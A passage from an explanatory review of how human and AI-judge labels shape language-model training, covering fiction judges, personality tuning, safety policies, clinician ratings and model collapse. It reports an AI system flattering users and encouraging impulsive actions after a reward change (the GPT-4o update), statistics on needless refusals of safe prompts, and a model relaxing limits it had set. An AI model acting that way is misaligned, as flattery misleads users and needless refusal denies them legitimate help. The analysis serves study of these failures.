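The researchers then had language models write stories for the same prompts. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric model ranked highest a scene between a master and an apprentice that met every criterion for rising action and payoff but none for voice. The full model ranked highest a first-person account with no dialogue that met every criterion for voice but none for rising action and payoff. On average, the full model's top story ranked at about the 70th percentile under the rubric model, while the rubric model's top story ranked at about the 60th under the full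 model. This suggests that selecting by rubric sacrifices more of the unstated preference than selecting by the full model sacrifices of the rubric score. However, the full model had the rubric scores as input, which explains part of the asymmetry, and the researchers did not train a language model to write using either signal.

Human choices partly serve to show which qualities of a response matter most. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 qualities. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. For instance, the judges found one home workout plan more specific and another more insightful, but split 8 to 11 on which was better. Learning new weights for the qualities from reference labels raised the judges' average agreement with those labels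 from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets where Cao and colleagues varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256.

Not all the reference labels came from people, but the result suggests that a few hundred human choices can largely correct a judge's priorities. Such choices can't close the whole articulability gap, because the rubric model in Spangher and colleagues' study already had weights fitted to human choices.

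### AI judges of fiction

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, with upvotes deciding the winner of each pair. To make the comparisons fair, they required each story to have at least ten upvotes and dropped pairs with nearly equal votes. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it had not won just by being on the site longer. Because 65% of the winners were longer than the losers, the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

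Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge that worked from instructions alone, agreed with the voters on 73% of pairs. Reward models with seven or eight billion parameters, trained on 43,827 older pairs, reached 78%. When a trained judge had to write out its reasoning before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%. Careful pairing mattered more than the number of pairs, since a small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about dates levelled off at 65%. Newer prompted judges may have closed the reward models' small lead of five points.

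Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found some patterns in the voters' taste. Winners often had a twist or unexpected humour, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents by being absurdly polite. Losers were often dry or confusing, but grammatical mistakes didn't generally distinguish them from winners.

AI judges do worse when they rate AI-written stories on a fixed scale. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), human readers and an AI judge rated 100 human stories from the same forum and 100 stories by five language models. They used a scale of 1 to 5 and were not shown who had written the stories.

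| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the two groups of stories about equally, with significant differences only for authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI writing. But the size of the bias varies considerably by criterion. The judge gave AI stories a much larger advantage than readers did for novelty, but almost the same advantage for creativity.

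The judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity. This is a more serious problem for training, because a model would have nothing to learn from identical scores. Even on the human stories, where scores varied more, the judge's surprise ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with the readers'. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, which is easier to count. The study used a single judge, and asking it to compare stories instead of scoring them would have avoided the ceiling on scores.

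Other judges show a similar pattern. In *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), seven models rated short Persian literary texts written by people. The average correlation between their ratings and human ratings was 0.40 for originality, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Giving the judges examples, pooling their votes or having them debate did not consistently improve the results.

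### A judge that did improve style

A judge can still help when it reliably recognises the stylistic fault. Chinese readers complain of an "AI flavour" in machine-written text, including stock constructions such as "not only … but even more", stiff connectives and repetition. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, first tried to reduce it in a 0.6-billion-parameter model by adding information about speech. One reward measured how closely the rhythm of the text, when read aloud by software, resembled that of human writing. The model improved on this measure, but a person comparing 16 pairs blind chose the supposedly better text eight times, the result expected from guessing.

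Qian then used an AI judge, which had to pass a test on pairs with known answers before labelling anything. It got all 16 right. Two separate copies of the judge compared each pair of the model's own drafts in opposite orders, and Qian trained the model only on pairs where they agreed. Direct preference optimisation on 89 pairs took four and a half minutes. On new prompts, the trained model won 18 comparisons with the original, lost two and tied four, and the measured repetition fell to zero.

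When Qian used 240 pairs, the typical answer shrank to 75 characters, though the prompt had asked for about 300. The judge had preferred the shorter text in 68% of the training pairs, and the model learned brevity along with style. Adding a small reward for imitating the chosen texts restored some of the length and kept most of the improvement in style.

The same judge supplied the labels and graded the result, and Qian has not confirmed that people share its preference. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can remove a fault someone has already named, but much weaker evidence that the judge's preferences match what readers enjoy. It also depended on people, because the calibration pairs used human writing as examples of text without the fault.

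### Professional writers and voters

Much of the evidence about fiction comes from one Reddit forum, r/WritingPrompts. *LitBench* uses it, as does the story task in Spangher and colleagues' study, and the human stories in Tutone and colleagues' study come from it. A reward model trained on the forum's votes learns what Reddit users like, which may not be what a literary editor likes.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely and judge individual expressions. An expression counted as creative only if it was original, made sense and suited its context. The odds of the writers finding an expression creative were about half as high in passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as in fiction from the *New Yorker*. One GPT-5 character spoke "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is unusual but did not work in its context.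 The writers judged the statistically rarest quarter of expressions not creative about 91% of the time, so a reward for unusual wording would mostly have encouraged expressions they did not find creative.

These writers were harder on AI prose than the survey readers, who rated AI stories about as highly as human ones. Expertise explains at most part of the difference, because the writers compared AI prose with the *New Yorker* and the survey readers compared it with Reddit. The part of the study on the two leading models used only five passages from each. AI judges did better on novelty than the scores for surprise would suggest. In a separate dataset, their novelty ratings agreed with experts' preferences more closely than a statistical measure of rare wording did.

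Academic papers give more direct evidence that experts and crowds value different things. In Spangher and colleagues' data, the criteria that predict citations and those that predict prizes have a rank correlation of only 0.47. They also note that in experiments with cultural markets, the same work could become popular or fail depending on what people could see of others' choices.

Pooling everyone's labels hides such disagreements. Suppose 70% of voters prefer a story with a clever twist, while 80% of professional writers prefer a quieter one. If a developer collects 90 labels from voters and 10 from writers, 63 + 2 = 65 of the labels will favor the twist. A reward model trained on the pool learns to predict that people prefer the twist 65% of the time, and its score doesn't show that most writers disagreed. Keeping the groups' labels separate would preserve that information, but the developer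 would still have to decide whose taste the model should follow.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot's personality raises the same question, but is harder to judge because people may like a response at first and regret it later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

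The update included better use of a user's past conversations, fresher data, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a modest change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

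candid = 0.8 − 0.3w and flattering = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.40 it scores 0.02 higher, and at 0.45 about 0.015 lower. Training moves the model towards the higher-scoring answer, however small the difference. OpenAI's account gives no weights and does not separate the effects of the individual changes, so its explanation of the ratings' role remains a best guess.

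Before release, automatic evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for. The company had to choose between the good test results and an impression that nobody could yet explain, and it released the update.

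By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them adjust the chatbot's behaviour. It later added that personality problems could now block a release even when user tests looked good, that it would evaluate sycophancy separately, and that it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

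Users' ratings encouraged the flattery, and human testers warned against it. The users rated single answers as they received them, while the testers spent much longer with the model and knew OpenAI's written description of how it should behave. Collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have helped, because they already measured immediate approval accurately enough and OpenAI wanted something else.

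### Personality tuning and loss of variety

Developers now tune several personalities for one model, and a small mistake in the reward for one personality can spread to the others. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports, citing OpenAI's investigation, that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

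The remaining third of the mentions came from responses that were not supposed to be nerdy. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as demonstrations or preference data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

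Even an accurate record of human preferences can reduce variety. Suppose a model writes two kinds of opening equally often, and people prefer the first kind 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives the first kind a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β at 0.1, the value Qian used, the odds become e^2.0, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model uses the first kind of opening 88% of the time. At a β of 0.05 it does so 98% of the time. A slight majority preference has become a fixed habit, and the 45% who preferred the other opening rarely see it.

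Comparisons are also a poor way to notice such habits, whether a person or a model makes them. A single goblin metaphor can be charming, and an annotator who reads one response has no reason to mark it down, because the fault appears only across many responses. OpenAI's employees noticed it in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, where the same creatures kept turning up.

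## Human labels for difficult safety cases

Safety is easier to put into words than style, so developers automated most safety labels early. A model should refuse to write working malware but should explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. A written policy can cover both requests, and an AI judge can apply it to millions of responses. A model can err by helping with something harmful (harmful compliance) or by declining something harmless (needless refusal), and training against one error tends to produce more of the other.

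Requests are hard to label when the right response depends on facts missing from the text or on questions not covered by the policy. A question about a fatal dose may come from a nurse or from someone planning suicide. The same business may be legal in one country and criminal in another. Rules also conflict, for instance when respecting a distressed person's wishes would mean leaving out the helpline. People still decide such cases, although they now often do so by writing policies or tests instead of labels.

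### Rule-Based Rewards

A company's instructions for its safety annotators can also serve as a prompt for a language model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method built on this idea at OpenAI. The method starts with a policy that sorts requests into types and assigns each type one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is gentler, such as an empathetic reply that still withholds methods of self-harm. The model should comply with all other requests.

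The researchers broke each ideal response into propositions, statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They labelled these by hand for 518 responses, called the gold set, and revised the AI grader's instructions until its answers matched their labels well. The largest grader reached 93.6% accuracy and the smallest only 43.8%, so the method depended on a capable model.

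The grader then scored everything else. It estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the reward in training is

total reward = reward model's score + Σ (weight × probability).

Suppose someone asks for malware, and a reward model that has learned only what is helpful gives a harmful answer 2.0 and any refusal 0.5. A grader also scores three propositions about each response, giving 0.95 to each true one and 0.05 to each false one. These scores are multiplied by weights of +2 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −2 for complying, then added to the reward model's score. The total is 0.15 for the harmful answer, 1.35 for a judgmental refusal and 2.25 for a plain refusal.

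No person had to rank responses to set the weights. A model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, including an ideal one and an unacceptable one, and an optimiser searched for weights that scored each better response at least one point above the worse ones. In the example, the plain refusal scores only 0.9 points above the judgmental one, so the optimiser would slightly increase the penalty for judgmental language.

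Researchers who knew the policy well then compared three models without knowing which was which.

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues weight unsafe responses and needless refusals equally, and by that measure the model trained with rules does better. But the model trained on human labels is better if a developer considers one percentage point of unsafe responses more than about 4.5 times as bad as one point of needless refusals.

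An earlier model trained on the human labels refused every safe prompt in the test. The labels included a refusal marked as a bad response for only a third of the safe prompts, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Some annotators also favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users outside the US. OpenAI could correct a rule immediately, but it had to repair or replace faulty labels.

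The method left people to decide the policy, and Mu and colleagues assume that the company has already done so. Borderline requests were also harder to sort. Human labels agreed with 96% of the automatic soft-refusal labels and 90% of the hard-refusal labels, but only 85% of the labels that allowed the model to comply, a group that deliberately included borderline requests.

### Training on the policy text

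A model trained on safety labels has to infer the policy from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the policy directly to the o-series models, which reason before they answer. OpenAI gives a model a prompt along with the relevant part of the policy and has it reason about both. A reward model that is also given the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI runs reinforcement learning with the same reward model. People write the policy but don't label any answers.

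In OpenAI's example, a user asks in an encoded message for a payment method for an adult website that the police can't trace. The model reasons that running such a site might be legal, but that hiding from the police suggests wrongdoing, and it refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-4o. The refusal still depends on a judgment that people made when they wrote the policy, since someone in a country that bans legitimate speech might have a good reason to hide from the police.

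For GPT-5, OpenAI moved from judging the user's intent to judging the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for partial help or a safe alternative. This helps with requests that could serve good or bad purposes, because the model no longer has to choose between full help and none, but someone must still decide how much detail is too much.

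### From one decision to a rule, a rubric and a test

Suppose a user writes, "My brother is using heroin again and won't stop. How do I keep him alive?" It would be needless for the model to reply only that it can't discuss illegal drugs, but harmful for it to add doses and injection instructions to an explanation of how to treat an overdose. After consulting an addiction doctor, the developer decides that the model should explain emergency care but leave out doses and injection technique.

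The decision becomes a rule covering anyone who asks how to protect a person who uses illegal drugs. It also becomes a rubric, with invented weights here:

| Criterion | Weight | Refusal | Answer with doses | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the signs of an overdose and what to do | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Names help available where the user lives | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Responds to the user's fear | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
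| Gives doses or injection instructions | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Score (total divided by 9) | | 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The intended answer scores highest by a wide margin, but the dangerous answer still scores slightly higher than the refusal. A penalty of more than 9 points would reverse the order of those two. An AI judge can't find the right penalty by reading the responses, because the penalty depends on how much worse the developer considers the dangerous answer than the refusal.

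Finally, the request becomes a test for later models, along with variants that need different answers. In one, the user then asks for a dose. In another, the brother is already unconscious, so the model should begin with the emergency number. In a third, the user is in a country where naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, requires a prescription.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a similar case from testing Claude Fable 5.1. The model declined to give a requested injection dose, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such responses even though they discouraged drug use. These responses help explain why the model gave harmless responses to only 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had already found Claude Opus 5's answers too detailed in some conversations about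 reducing harm.

With claude.ai's safety instructions, Fable 5.1's rate rose to 99.5%, and its refusals of benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. This looks like a good tradeoff, but a grader who accepted harm reduction would have found less to correct in the responses given without the instructions.

The classifier that guards Claude Fable 5 against biological misuse had been blocking benign requests. To reduce this, Anthropic rewrote the definitions of allowed and forbidden content, asked internal and external experts for feedback, and used the result to make new training data. It then checked that the retrained classifier still caught harmful requests.

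### Clinicians and crisis conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest published expert programme. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal responses or analysed the model's replies, while others rated the safety of responses or advised on the general approach.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found that, compared with GPT-4o, the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer about emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' work. Two clinicians reached the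 same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's automatic tests rated the updated model 91% compliant on difficult self-harm conversations, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. These tests measure how well a response fits OpenAI's written descriptions of good behaviour, so a response can pass them that some clinicians would still consider wrong.

Anthropic trains Claude to handle conversations about suicide and self-harm using both human preference data and data based on its own account of Claude's character. In-house experts advise on which behaviour to reward. Anthropic also works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which consults clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and refused 0.075% of benign ones. Anthropic also tested ambiguous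 messages but gives no separate score for them. In longer conversations, which varied in severity, the model responded appropriately 86% of the time.

Google has published less. In *An update on our mental health work*, Bell and Richardson (2026) write that clinical experts helped design the panel that connects Gemini users with crisis support, and that clinical staff work with engineers on its responses. They don't say how many experts were involved or how often the experts agreed.

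By 2026 the companies were testing more of this behaviour in long conversations with simulated users. Anthropic's policy experts write each user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays the user. The experts also read transcripts and found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had found out what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in adversarial conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. The two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's fixed self-harm conversations (93.4% and 93.7%), and trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI plans to investigate the difference. It also applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, so the right answer can depend on an estimate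 of the user's age.

### When experts disagree

Some disagreement among experts is noise. A tired clinician may misread a response or give it a 3 one day and a 4 the next. More ratings reduce the effect of such errors, but they don't help when experts apply different standards.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that three psychiatrists applied different standards. After a 90-minute joint training session, they independently rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, using a scale of 1 to 5. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the responses. They disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about ADHD, although the difference was modest.

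The raters disagreed most about how clearly a response stated the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, and almost always gave a 2 when a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores were 2.13 and 3.82, and the midpoint of 2.97 doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's standard.

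Narrower questions would help here. The two psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response contains the reminder and whether it suggests professional help. OpenAI's propositions similarly separate an apology from a refusal. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) divides a good response into separate codes for naming the danger, showing concern, urging the person to seek support, giving a specific contact and inviting further conversation. The developer must still make the policy decision about which elements to require.

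The study is small, and it can't fully separate noise from principled disagreement because nobody rated the same response twice. Its description of the strict psychiatrist as strict throughout is also doubtful, because Jafari and colleagues define 5 as the best score on every quality but later treat this psychiatrist's high scores for harm as signs of greater harm. Still, the interviews and the pattern of 2s are good evidence that more ratings would not have settled the question about AI's limits.

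An AI judge can hide this kind of disagreement. A judge trained on pooled labels learns the majority's standard, as with taste in fiction. A judge working from a vague policy may interpret it in its own way, so consistently that the question looks settled.

High agreement with experts can also mislead. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge of simulated counselling agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of verdicts, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement). Two graders who each randomly label 90% of responses harmful would agree 82% of the time.

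A model can have a low overall error rate and still miss many of the most dangerous cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings with clinicians' and found that GPT-4o underestimated a high potential for harm in 4.5% of all comparisons. But most comparisons involved safer responses, and the published totals suggest that GPT-4o missed roughly one in five of the cases that a clinician considered highly dangerous.

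Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before rating, and that developers keep the ratings separate and treat strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. This works best for a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, because developers of a general chatbot can't know which psychiatrist's standard would suit the next user. Partnership on AI (2026), a group of companies and civil society organizations, is calling for shared guidance on suicide and self-harm, which suggests that the industry has not settled its policy either.

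Standards may also differ between countries and social groups. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, an earlier dataset in which annotators' demographic backgrounds predicted their disagreements about safety. The psychiatrists in their study all trained in the United States. OpenAI draws on clinicians who have practised in 60 countries, but it doesn't break down their agreement figures by country. Anthropic's refusal rates combine seven languages, which could hide a problem in one of them. If a model needlessly refused 0.1% of requests in six languages and 1.8% in the seventh, the average would still be 0.34%.

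## Drift when models learn from model judgments

A mistaken label does limited damage if developers use it once, but a small error can grow with every round when each model trains on the output and judgments of earlier ones. This drift involves three separate processes, though people often call all of them model collapse. A model trained on its own text loses rare outputs, even if nobody judges that text. A model optimised for too long against a flawed judge earns higher scores for worse answers. A model trained on the output of a closely related model can also pick up traits that the text never mentions. Keeping some human text in the training data mainly protects rare outputs. It does much less to correct a flawed judge, which requires new human labels, or to prevent inherited traits.

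### Losing rare outputs

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's stories has no dialogue, and developers train the next model on 1,000 of its stories. There is a 37% chance that the sample will contain no such story, and if models reproduce only what they have seen, no later model will write one. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show that if every generation copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, eventually only one output remains. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency, so variety disappears even without any bias in favour of one output.

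Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Meta language model repeatedly, each time on text from the previous generation. Later generations predicted the original text less well. They produced more of the text that the first model rated as likely, along with some passages it would never have produced. When every generation kept a random 10% of the original data, predictions worsened only slightly. The researchers generated the text by searching for the most probable continuation, which probably reduced variety faster than ordinary sampling would have.

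In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new data usually adds to old data instead of replacing it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated alongside the originals.

A simple example is a chain of linear models in which each generation adds some random error. If each generation's data replace all earlier data, the errors add up in full. If data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the total data and adds a squared error proportional to 1/i². The total squared error then never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's. The table shows the total squared error, with the first generation's set to 1.

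| Training data | After 20 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic set only | 20 | 100 |
| Latest synthetic set only, but larger each time | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all synthetic sets | 1.60 | 1.63 |

The reply is convincing about runaway collapse, but accumulation can still make models worse. Image models in the same study worsened slowly and stopped generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which accumulated synthetic data led to a poorer final model than real data alone. The "original" stories in the first study were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

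Developers can also filter what a model writes before training on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that the filter can be imperfect. Suppose a share p of the generated answers is wrong, and a verifier keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct answers form the majority of what remains if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or

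p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

If a verifier keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, most of the answers it keeps will be correct as long as the generator is wrong less than 75% of the time. In theory, with unlimited data and two possible answers, a classifier trained on the kept answers is perfectly accurate when the generator's error rate is below 75% and always wrong when it is above.

Finding a suitable filter is harder than the formula suggests. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 summarise news articles, then selected summaries for retraining. Selecting by word overlap with human-written summaries worked best, but it required a human summary of every article. Selecting by the probability Llama 2 assigned to each summary also helped. Selecting by Llama 3's probabilities did no better than chance, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries. Llama 3 might have done better if asked to judge the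 summaries directly.

### Selection that compounds

Some training loops already include human choices. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens if developers keep training models on such choices.

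Suppose a person or judge gives each output x a score r(x) and picks from a large batch, with the chance of picking an output proportional to e^r, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The next model learns the chosen outputs perfectly, so its probabilities are

p₁(x) = p₀(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p₀).

The same multiplication happens in every round. After t rounds, p_t(x) is therefore proportional to

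p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x)).

If A scores 0.2 higher than B, people prefer A only 55% of the time. Twenty rounds multiply the odds of A against B by e^4, or about 55, so a model that began by producing the two equally often now produces A 98% of the time. If each round offered a choice between only two candidates, the model would produce A about 89% of the time.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of this kind are equivalent to one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength β = 1/t. Twenty rounds therefore correspond to a β of 0.05, the value at which a slight preference for one kind of opening became a fixed habit.

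Human data sets a floor. If a share λ of every round's data comes from a fixed human source, the next model is

p_(t+1) = λ × p_human + (1 − λ) × p_selected.

The second term can't be negative, so every output keeps at least λ times its human frequency. If λ is 10% and people use openings A and B equally often, B can't fall below 5%. With the same 0.2 score gap, B settles at about 21%, because the human data also slows A's growth in every round. The floor is less reassuring for rare outputs, since an idea that appears in one human text in 10,000 could fall as low as one in 100,000.

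The formula is better evidence about the direction of the pressure than about how fast models drift, because it omits several features of real training. It keeps the scores fixed, whereas developers collect new comparisons and replace their judges. Under the formula, an output the first model never produced stays at zero probability, whereas reinforcement learning can find new behaviour. Real models also generalise, so training on one story changes the probability of similar ones. Many developers start each new model from fresh pretraining instead of retraining the last one.

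Experiments with images show the same pattern. Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 small pictures per round and kept 2,500 based on a score. When the score was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence, whatever the subject, the mix of subjects still became uneven because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two thirds of the training images were real, the mix stayed roughly even and the average score still rose.

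People's tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let a simulated user's preferences shift towards whatever the model produced. Without real data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, the images became mostly cats instead. With 90% real images, the mix stayed close to even for both starting preferences.

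The changing preferences contributed little to this result, since they moved by only 1% of the gap per round and varying that rate mainly changed how quickly it emerged. The accompanying theorem guarantees a single stable outcome if the synthetic share is small enough, which at the experiment's settings means less than one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is a worst case, and the experiment suggests that far less real data is enough.

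The choice of real data also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep four of ten subjects above a target of 8%. All four fell below it when half the data was real and spread evenly over the ten subjects. They stayed above it with only a third of the data real when the real images were chosen to favour them. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against deliberately misleading choices.

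### The Alignment Game

A company and its users both select what a model learns from. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop with two groups. The Owner picks from the model's outputs by a Bradley-Terry rule, and the developers retrain the model on those choices. The Public then picks from the new model's outputs, and its choices join the data for the next round. Each group's scores for outputs stay fixed, and the original data shrink to a negligible share of the training data.

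The outcome depends on which outputs each group scores highest:

- If the two groups have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially fast. With a single shared favourite, the model ends up producing only that.
- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive. An Owner who likes short or neutral answers best and a Public that likes neutral or funny ones best end up with neutral answers.
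- If they share no favourites, the Owner's survive, and the Public's scores decide which of those remain.

Perfect agreement therefore destroys variety. Falahati and colleagues suggest that some disagreement may be healthy, but in their model disagreement also fails to preserve variety and only changes which outputs survive.

Their impossibility theorem states that no loop of this kind can combine three properties that a designer might want when the groups disagree: outputs that only one group favours remain available, both groups have equal influence, and the result does not depend on the model's starting point. Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which property to give up. This overstates the choice, because giving up equal influence doesn't save the Public's favourites that the Owner doesn't share. Those outputs disappear in every case they analyse.

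The theorem also depends on the original data fading away. A fixed share of human data in every round keeps both groups' favourites available. If that share is large enough, Wei and colleagues' result shows that the outcome also stops depending on the starting point, and nothing then prevents the two groups from having equal influence. The human data would permanently affect the outcome, so somebody would have to decide whose writing to include.

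The Owner's priority is the least secure result. If both groups' choices multiplied the odds as in the simple formula, the sum of their scores would determine what survived. Suppose the Owner gives A 1.0 and B 0.9, while the Public gives A 0 and B 1.0. The sum favours B by 1.9 to 1.0, but under the theorem, A survives. A test with GPT-2, an early language model, is inconclusive. The groups preferred different sentence lengths, and the average settled at around four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result could be either a compromise or a win for the Owner.

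### Models that train on each other

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that when two models learn from each other's output, more human selection can harm even the model that receives it.

Here is an invented example. A text model writes captions, and an image model learns from them and supplies material for the next captions. Users care only about accuracy. Human selection directly raises the captions' accuracy by 1 unit and lowers their vividness by 1. Suppose that half of any change in vividness returns through the image model as vividness, and that 0.9 of it returns as accuracy, because dull captions lead to vague pictures. Once both models settle,

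vividness = 0.5 × vividness − 1, so vividness = −2

accuracy = 0.9 × vividness + 1 = −0.8.

The selection favoured accurate captions, but accuracy ended up lower. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, but with their numbers, each round of training would multiply deviations by about 1.6, so the models would never settle. Selecting for accuracy can lower it even without this instability, as happens here with smaller numbers.

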